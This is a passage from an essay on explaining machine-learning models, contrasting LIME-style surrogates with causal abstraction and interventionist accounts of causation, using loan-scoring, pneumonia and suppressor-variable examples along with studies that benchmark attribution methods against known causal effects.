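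Tracing a process also does not show which parts of it matter. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, the cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, and the cue ball passes some of it to the eight ball. The chalk follows the same path as the momentum but does not explain why the eight ball moved. Telling the two apart requires asking what would have happened without the chalk. Likewise, a log of every number the bank's model calculated for one applicant would not by itself show how much the score depends on income.

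Requiring an explanation to describe internal steps also raises the question of how many steps are enough. Two computers might run lender A's program, one adding numbers bit by bit and the other looking up the answers in a table. If the surrogate is defective because it gives the same description of A and B, then "A adds income and savings first" is also defective, because it gives the same description of both computers. Mechanists avoid this regress by denying that more detail is always better. As Yao says, one can explain how a program works without describing the electrons in the processor. An explanation should include the details that make a difference to the contrast someone asks about.

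This narrows the disagreement to whether a description with no internal steps can explain anything. The interventionist seems to have the better case. Physiologists can use Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to work out how a nerve impulse would change if there were less sodium outside the cell, which is a causal question even for someone who knows nothing about ion channels. Craver's account, as Yao presents it, also treats the activities in a mechanism as causes in Woodward's sense. If dependence under interventions makes one part of a mechanism relevant to another, it is hard to see why the same dependence of a model's output on its input should explain nothing.

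Still, the mechanist is right that the surrogate doesn't show how lender A's program reached 6. Someone who asks that wants to know about the partial sum, and no weight in the surrogate corresponds to it.

### Why an applicant might care about the internals

An applicant with no interest in a program's partial sums may still benefit from an explanation that draws on how the program works. Räz distinguishes the part of machine learning that someone wants to explain from the parts used to explain it. One can explain a score by querying the function at other inputs, or by citing the model that computes it and even the procedure that trained the model. Räz calls it a misconception that the internals are irrelevant to people who only ask about outputs.

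Suppose a lender's program sets the score to 0 for anyone who has changed address three times in a year. The queries used to fit a surrogate around an applicant who has never moved might never trigger this rule, but anyone who reads the program can find it. Reading a program can also prove that it will never do something. If a program only adds up points, reading it shows that an extra point for savings can never lower the score, whereas a million queries might find no exception without proving that none exists.

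In both cases the internals matter because they help answer questions about inputs and outputs over a wider range, which makes the explanation deeper by Woodward's standard. An explanation that describes the internals also answers questions about changes to the program, such as the fault in the table, and these questions matter to the engineers who maintain it.

### Yao's four types of explanation

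Yao thinks that people who argue about "explanation" in AI often mean different things by the word, and proposes four types of explanation. Each type concerns either the model's mechanisms or its social setting, and either a particular case or general patterns. The questions in the last column apply the types to the bank.

| Type | Concerns | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Mechanisms, particular case | Why did the model return 0.40 for this applicant? |
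| Expectation | Mechanisms, general pattern | Can a higher income ever lower the score? |
| Explication | Social setting, particular case | Does this applicant understand the reason for the refusal? |
| Role | Social setting, general pattern | Should a bank use such a model to refuse loans? |

Each type has its own standard of success and none replaces the others, but they can depend on one another. An explanation that an applicant finds clear is no use if it misdescribes the model, so Yao wants explications to be based on accurate diagnostics.

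Yao classes LIME as diagnostic, together with Shapley values and heatmaps of important pixels. LIME fits this type awkwardly because Yao defines diagnostic explanations as identifying mechanisms within a model, and LIME cannot distinguish lender A's mechanism from lender B's. The classification makes more sense under Yao's other criterion, which sorts methods by where they help people intervene. LIME identifies input features that someone could change to get a different output from a particular trained model. The diagnostic type therefore combines two tasks that need different evidence: finding the inputs that matter and finding the steps that connect them to the output.

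Yao also recommends calling such methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people do not give them too much authority. Yao compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder, which gives investigators data about the last moments of a flight but does not explain the crash by itself.

### How to test a claim about internal steps

Finding out how a model computes its output requires intervening on its internal variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a tiny neural network that answers true or false. For the input (0, 1), its two internal values are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting the first internal value to 1.34 without changing the input raises the output to 0.48, which counts as true. A surrogate makes no prediction about this experiment, because the input never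 changes.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Call the simple model H and the network L. An alignment assigns each variable in H its own set of variables in L, with a rule for translating their values, and it may leave some of L's variables out. H is an abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i on L that has a counterpart ω(i) in H,

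τ(L under i) = H under ω(i),

where τ translates the state of L into the terms of H. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as carrying out the matching intervention in the simple model.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input and record an internal value, then run it on another input and overwrite the corresponding value with the recorded one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y and then adds z, as lender A's program does.

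Their example replaces the partial sum for the input (1, 2, 3) with the one for (4, 5, 6). The hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and lender A's program gives 12. Lender B's also gives 12, but only because 1 + 5 + 6 happens to equal 4 + 5 + 3. If the partial sum comes from (4, 5, 9) instead, the hypothesis still predicts 12 and A's program still gives 12, but B's gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

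Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the hypothesis agree. Over all possible pairs of inputs, it is 100% for A and 6.7% for B. Aligning the hypothesis's partial sum with B's stored income points, or with both of B's internal values together, raises B's accuracy only to 10%. The test therefore distinguishes A from B, which experiments on their inputs alone cannot do.

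Under a weaker test, where H contains only an input and an output, H is an abstraction of both A and B. Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that LIME's fidelity is a special case of their measure of approximate abstraction, in which the only interventions set the input to a nearby value. A surrogate therefore meets the same kind of standard as a hypothesis about mechanisms, but over a much smaller set of interventions.

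Interchange interventions can also distinguish between real networks. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge how pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" are logically related. A model based on BERT, a widely used neural network, got 88% of a difficult test set right, and an older kind of network got 46%. They then used interchange interventions to test whether the networks computed the intermediate steps of a logical procedure for the task, such as the relation between the two sentences' objects. The BERT model partly did, but they found no such structure in the older network.

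According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models aim for an approximate match between an explanation and the model's internal workings. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms but now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

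### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks make similar mistakes. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations, including convincing heatmaps of important pixels, from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Searches for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, find many incompatible ones.

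Explanations based on causal abstraction can also be rationalizations, even though they describe the model's internal workings. The paper cites a proof that existing methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. If the rule that translates a network's internal values is flexible enough, a hypothesis can score well on interchange interventions even though the network does not implement it.

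The proposed remedy is to run the same method on many randomized copies of the network and see how often it does as well as on the real one. If k of B random copies do at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the representations of individual words, and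 random layers passed it on, so doing better than guessing did not show that the trained layers had produced it.

For LIME, however, a test against random networks could check whether a surrogate is evidence that the network has learned something, but not whether the surrogate is accurate. A network with random weights still computes a function, and its output still depends on its input. If the bank had installed such a network by mistake, an accurate surrogate would still show how an applicant's score varied with income. The surrogate would be misleading only if someone took it as evidence that the network had learned something about repayment.

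### Which queries LIME can answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "surrogate" for any simpler description that answers causal queries about a system, including circuits and probes. Finding an explanation then requires three choices: a set of queries with an importance for each, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the smallest average error,

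L(e) = average over queries q of D(the system's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the task does not have a unique answer, and researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

The paper gives a small example of such a tie. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal variables A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting B to 0 tests whether A alone can account for the behaviour. The output is still correct for both inputs, and it is also correct if A is set to 0 instead. So circuits with only A, only B or both fit equally well, and preferring smaller circuits still leaves two. The output is overdetermined, as in the forest fire example. A further experiment breaks the tie. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, which the circuit with only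 B fails to predict. The matching experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A.

The paper's survey of methods describes feature attributions such as SHAP as additive surrogates for answering queries about inputs near the original. LIME fits this description because its queries are altered inputs and its admissible explanations are weighted sums. The average error L(e) is then LIME's loss without the complexity penalty, divided by the total importance of the queries.

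LIME's task usually has only one solution among weighted sums. If the queries vary the features separately, only weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit the two lenders' programs without error.

If explanations can be programs instead of weighted sums, the answer is no longer unique. Lender A's program and lender B's both fit every query about inputs perfectly, so drawing more altered inputs cannot distinguish them. LIME can therefore support the claim that an extra point for savings would raise the score by 1, but not any claim about which numbers the program adds first. Testing a claim about the order of addition requires a query about the partial sum and an explanation with a variable for it.

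## Explaining the model and explaining the world

Jack's question about his diagnosis has two readings. He may want to know what about the model led it to return this disease for his data. Or he may accept the diagnosis and want to know what in his body accounts for a rare disease without symptoms. Watson treats these as questions at two levels of abstraction, that of the model and that of the system it describes. In his view, researchers often argue about whether explanations are faithful without saying which level they mean.

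Dr. Jill's query about heart rate is at the level of the model. She cannot learn from any number of such queries what would happen to the disease if Jack's heart slowed down, which is a question at the level of the system. Heart rate may only be a proxy for an unmeasured process that drives the disease. Or it may be so closely tied to another measurement that neither can change alone in a living body, in which case her altered record describes a biologically impossible patient. The usual obstacles to causal inference, which Watson thinks disappear when one studies a fixed model, all apply at the level of the system.

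Even when the goal is to explain the model rather than the world, causal inference is easy only for the model's own inputs. People often want explanations in terms of larger features, such as fluid in the lungs on an X-ray, rather than pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* notes that unmeasured variables can then confound the relationship between these features and the predictions. For example, if one hospital's X-rays show more fluid and also carry a printed marker, the model's output may rise with the fluid only because the model responds to the marker.

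### The pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

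The project was also testing a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma may also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

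The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. A hospital that used them to decide on admissions might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept their risk low. The team could have fixed this problem in several ways, such as removing asthma from the data, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. They might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowered risk, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but whose weight for asthma anyone could see and change.

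Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on project data covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

An accurate surrogate for one of the neural networks would presumably have given asthma a negative weight, correctly describing both the network and the death rates in the data. Suppose that 11% of other patients died, and that 5% of asthmatics died when treated in intensive care but 30% would have died at home. The surrogate would associate asthma with a 6-point fall in the death rate, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs to know that doing so would raise the risk of death by 25 points.

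Intensive care is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of both, although Watson describes the pattern as confounding. As long as hospitals kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, asthma may really have lowered their risk of dying from pneumonia. In Woodward's terms, the generalization was not invariant under changes in treatment, and the model's purpose was to change who got treated.

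### A perfect surrogate that misleads about the world

The asthma pattern at least reflected a real difference in death rates, but a model can also depend heavily on a feature that has no relation to the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is x₁ = z + n, where n is a disturbance independent of z, and the second is x₂ = n. This is like weighing fruit in a bowl, where the scale shows the combined weight and a label gives the weight of the bowl. If n is also 1 or −1, with equal probability, there are four equally common cases.

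| Outcome z | Disturbance n | x₁ = z + n | x₂ = n | Model: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The model subtracts the second feature from the first and is always right. With only the first feature, it could not determine the outcome when the value was 0, and would be right 75% of the time overall. With only the second, it would do no better than chance, because that feature is 1 in half the cases of each outcome.

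Since the model is a weighted sum, LIME's core procedure recovers it exactly, with weights of 1 and −1, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity for every input. But anyone who reads the weights as facts about the world would think that the second feature lowers the outcome as strongly as the first raises it.

| Change | Effect on the model's output | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters x₁ as 1 higher | +1 | 0 |
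| Someone enters x₂ as 1 higher | −1 | 0 |
| The disturbance n really rises by 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the bowl really becomes heavier, both features rise together, so even the model's output stays the same. The reading's coefficient of 1 is not an effect on the outcome either, because the fruit causes the reading and not the reverse. For example, pressing down on the scale raises the reading without adding fruit.

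Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out how unusual a patient's blood pressure is. Suppressors can receive very large weights. More generally, if the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ when the informative feature has a weight of 1. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

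Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They list LIME among many methods that fail this requirement. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a prediction of flu from the symptoms LIME highlights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls this use of LIME unjustified because a doctor who saw a large weight on an irrelevant feature might reject a perfect model.

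Rudin's advice to use readable models does not solve the problem, because the model here is already fully readable. An auditor who found a large weight for age in the disease model might also wrongly conclude that age should be deleted. Deleting it would make the model worse for older patients, because the model would then count blood pressure that is normal for their age as a sign of disease.

However, the requirement is too strict for questions about causes. Many staircases have a light switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If people leave each switch up or down at random, neither switch's position is correlated with the light. Flipping either switch still changes the light, so a method that identified both switches as causes would be correct but fail the requirement.

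Knowing how the features vary together corrects part of the mistake. One method that Wilming and colleagues examine replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with four cases, this gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which correctly describes how each is associated with the outcome. The method needs data from real cases, because LIME samples each feature separately and so removes the correlations between them. Even with real data, the 1 describes an association and does not mean that the reading affects the fruit.

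Watson recommends conditional attributions for questions about the system, alongside a causal model of it. The conditional attributions do not help here, because they credit both features, since x₂ is informative about z once x₁ is known. When z is 1 and n is −1, each feature gets 0.5. Only the causal model shows that neither feature affects the outcome.

### Attributions tested against known answers

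In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of image classifiers reveal what the classifiers learned from their data. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped distinguish them. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help. The third had no watermarks. They trained neural networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

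The first group of networks did use the watermark. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then applied five methods that assign importance to pixels. All five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the informative or the uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The methods gave the area even more importance for networks trained without watermarks.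 A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information about any network, produced similar maps.

Some of this importance may be accurate, because an unfamiliar watermark can affect a network's output. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The images contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it.

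The five methods did not include LIME, which gives a patch weight only if greying it out tends to change the output, and so may be less sensitive to brightness and sharp edges. The study still shows that the experiment with wolves and huskies lacked a control. Snow is bright and easy to see, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not show participants a second classifier, trained with snow behind both animals, to check that LIME would stop highlighting it.

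Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared attributions directly with causal effects. They generated artificial tables of data from causal models they had written themselves, and so knew the true effect of every feature. For a feature Xᵢ and outcome Y they defined this as

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

with each feature scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the result divided by the standard deviation of Y. FADO is a neural network that they trained on such tables to predict these effects from the data alone. It does not explain a black-box model at all.

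The researchers tested several methods on 500 new causal models in each of eight settings. The correlation between a method's outputs and the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP and from 0.79 to 0.98 for FADO. SHAP did no better in any setting than the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome, which scored 0.52 to 0.64. The researchers did not test LIME, but a LIME surrogate of a linear regression model would reproduce the model's coefficients, which scored 0.13 to 0.59.

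Small causal models with two or three variables show where the methods differ. The table gives averages over 50 versions of each.

| Role of the feature | True effect | Regression coefficient | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the outcome directly | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Causes the outcome only through another feature | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Shares a measured cause with the outcome | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
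| Is an effect of the outcome | 0 | 1.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Is an effect of the outcome and of another feature | 0 | 1.64 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP assigns a value of 0.52 both to a feature that causes the outcome and to one that the outcome causes. The regression coefficients are also nearly the same in both cases. Both methods give almost no credit to a feature that affects the outcome only through another feature, because it adds nothing to a model that already includes the other one. The last row has the same structure as the example of the fruit in the bowl.

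FADO relies on assumptions of its own. Different causal models can produce the same data, and FADO then averages their effects, weighted by how common each kind of model was in its training. It did worst when the data did not determine the direction of causation (0.79) and when there were hidden common causes (0.83). It also failed on real data from a marketing experiment, to which Flaxman and colleagues had added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome. The column could not affect anything, but SHAP ranked it first, and FADO gave it an effect of 1.03. FADO also estimated the effect of the marketing email at about zero, which was too low. On 124 other randomized trials without such columns, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results.

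### Advice to applicants

A bank that refuses a loan may use a surrogate to tell the applicant what to change. The loan surrogate implies that, with a debt of 20, an income of about 47.4 would be enough. This is correct about the numbers in the application, to within the surrogate's error. But when applicants change one of their actual circumstances, others often change too.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes two effects that changing a feature can have on a model's output. The total effect includes any resulting changes in other features, while the direct effect holds those features fixed. A surrogate's weight is a direct effect. If half of any raise goes towards the debt, as in the earlier example, each extra thousand of income adds 0.02 to the fitted score, and an income of 44.6 thousand is enough. If someone borrows 10 thousand to move to a city where the pay is 10 thousand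 higher, the score falls by 0.025, although the weight for income is positive. To calculate these total effects, the applicant needs to know how one feature affects another, which neither the model nor the surrogate contains.

Advice that changes the score may not change the outcome. If insecure work leads people both to borrow and to default, paying off 10 thousand of debt raises the fitted score by 0.15 but may not improve the applicant's ability to repay. The higher score is enough for an applicant who only wants the loan, but the bank would be lending to someone no safer than before, who might then default.

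This kind of mistake could be worse in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe researchers who use explanations of models that predict deaths in intensive care to look for treatments. A condition may cause a symptom that helps a model detect it, and treating the symptom would then make the prediction more favorable without curing the patient. Haufe and colleagues think treatment recommendations based on such explanations are relevant only to changing the model's output and would be "irresponsible to apply to the target itself".

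### When a model's dependence is a causal effect

Under some conditions, a model trained only to predict does reveal causal effects. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the partial dependence plot, a common way to display how a model's output varies with one feature. To draw it, one sets the feature to a value x₁ for everyone in the data, leaves each person's other features x₂ as they are, and averages the model's outputs:

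PD(x₁) = average over people of f(x₁, x₂).

Pearl's formula for the effect of an intervention, known as back-door adjustment, has the same form:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = average over people of E[Y | x₁, x₂].

The two are equal if the model's output f is the true average outcome for people with given features and the other features meet the following conditions. They must not include any effect of the feature in question, and together they must block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome.

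A surrogate's weight describes the same dependence near one person instead of averaging it over everyone, so reading the weight as an effect on the outcome requires the same conditions. Each feature of the loan model may fail one of them. Debt is partly an effect of income, so the weight for income leaves out any effect a raise has through reducing debt. Insecure work, which the bank does not record, causes both debt and default, so the weight for debt may include the influence of insecure work. In the fruit example, the reading on the scale is an effect of the outcome itself, and no adjustment can make it a cause.

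Zhao and Hastie apply the method to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features account for all common causes of pollution and prices. The prices predicted by three black-box models barely changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until about 0.67, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to something unmeasured.

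In the same data, prices are generally higher further from the centres of employment. But a random forest's predicted prices fall with distance when the other features are held fixed, at least very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people pay more to live near work, and that central districts are cheaper for other reasons, such as crime. Distance probably affects some of those other features, so the first pattern is closer to the total effect of distance and the second to its direct effect. Neither pattern is wrong, but a surrogate would show only something like the second.

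They conclude that a causal reading requires a good predictive model, knowledge of the causal structure and a suitable way to display the results. They add that such plots suggest hypotheses and should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

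Researchers can also try to learn the causal structure from the data. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, reviews methods that do this with neural networks built for the purpose, but their results are unreliable. One method, run 100 times on the same data, found a true causal arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. Researchers can instead extract causal models from ordinary predictive networks, but Buijsman expects these models to miss confounders and often be wrong, and regards them as starting points for new explanations.

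### Link uncertainty and testable hypotheses

In work before the paper on idealization, Sullivan argued that scientists fail to understand the world with a model because of link uncertainty rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan's main example is Schelling's model of segregation. How someone programs it hardly matters, as long as there is evidence about how people choose where to live.

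*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) reports a criticism of this view by Räz and Beisbart, who distinguish a weak sense of understanding from a strong one. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 known structures, so plenty of evidence links it to real proteins. It has helped biologists understand proteins in general, which is the weak sense, but it does not provide a mechanism that explains why proteins fold as they do. Räz and Beisbart think scientists also need to understand the model to gain explanatory understanding, which is the strong sense.

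The pneumonia networks are a further difficulty for Sullivan's view. Much evidence linked their predictions to actual deaths, but none of it concerned asthmatics whom hospitals had sent home. Link uncertainty therefore depends on the question, and it can be low for predicting an outcome but high for predicting how an intervention would change it.

Boge and Mosig agree with Räz and Beisbart that understanding the world requires more than evidence for a model's predictions. But they think it is enough to know which features the model has learned, without knowing how it works. They cite physicists who trained a neural network to recognize signals from particle collisions. Giving the network extra quantities calculated from physical laws hardly improved it, while removing the information about those quantities from the data ruined its performance. The network had evidently learned the quantities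 by itself, although neither experiment showed how.

Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow view of explainable AI, on which it explains models, from a broad view, on which it can also help explain the world. LIME fits both. Scientists who trust a model's predictions could run LIME on many cases, look for patterns in the features it picks out, and infer a mechanism that would produce those patterns. Boge and Mosig argue that such outputs can help scientists understand real phenomena as part of a suitable research process, but only if the outputs, or the explanations they lead to, are testable like any other scientific explanation.

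The second thesis seems essential to the first. A feature that LIME picks out may be a cause of the outcome, an effect of it or a suppressor, and the weights do not show which. They can suggest a hypothesis, but someone then has to derive a falsifiable prediction from it. For example, if asthmatics survive pneumonia because of intensive care, their advantage should disappear in hospitals that do not give them priority, whereas it should remain if asthma somehow protects the lungs. Querying the network cannot decide between these explanations, but records from another hospital might.

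Boge and Mosig also use scurvy to show what an explanation adds to a reliable pattern. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Identifying vitamin C in the 1930s explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic version. Lind's rule was causal and tested by experiment, but nobody had known under what conditions it would hold.

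### What must be added to a surrogate

Consider a change that would give an applicant the features x. Let g be the surrogate's output for x and f the model's. Let m be the average outcome among people who already have those features, and c the average outcome if applicants like this one made the change. The surrogate's total error as a guide to what the change would do is

c − g = (c − m) + (m − f) + (f − g).

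In the loan example, an income of 50 with a debt of 20 gives g = 0.533 and f = 0.54. Suppose that 54% of people with this income and debt repay, but that only 45% of applicants like ours would repay after a raise, because their work would still be insecure. The total error is −0.083. The difference between the surrogate and the model contributes 0.007, and the difference between the model and the observed outcomes contributes nothing. The main source of error is c − m, which contributes −0.09. It is the difference between the repayment rate of applicants after a raise and that of people who already have the higher income.

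Fidelity concerns only f − g, which the bank can measure by querying the model. To estimate m − f, it has to compare the model's scores with the outcomes of new borrowers. It can do this only for the kinds of people it lends to, since applicants it refuses have no chance to repay.

For c − m, the bank needs causal knowledge that neither the model nor its accuracy provides. It has to specify what would change the applicant's income or debt, which other features would change as a result, and which common causes are missing from the data. It also has to assume that whatever connects the features to repayment will stay the same, unlike the treatment of asthmatics, which would have changed. With these additions, the surrogate's weights can be part of a causal explanation of repayment, although much of that explanation then depends on the added assumptions.

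The bank could test the result directly by paying off 5 thousand of other debts for each of some randomly chosen approved borrowers and comparing their repayments with those of the rest. The surrogate's weight for debt implies that repayment would rise by 7.5 percentage points for people near the applicant. If repayment did not improve, the weight would still correctly describe how the model scores an application.
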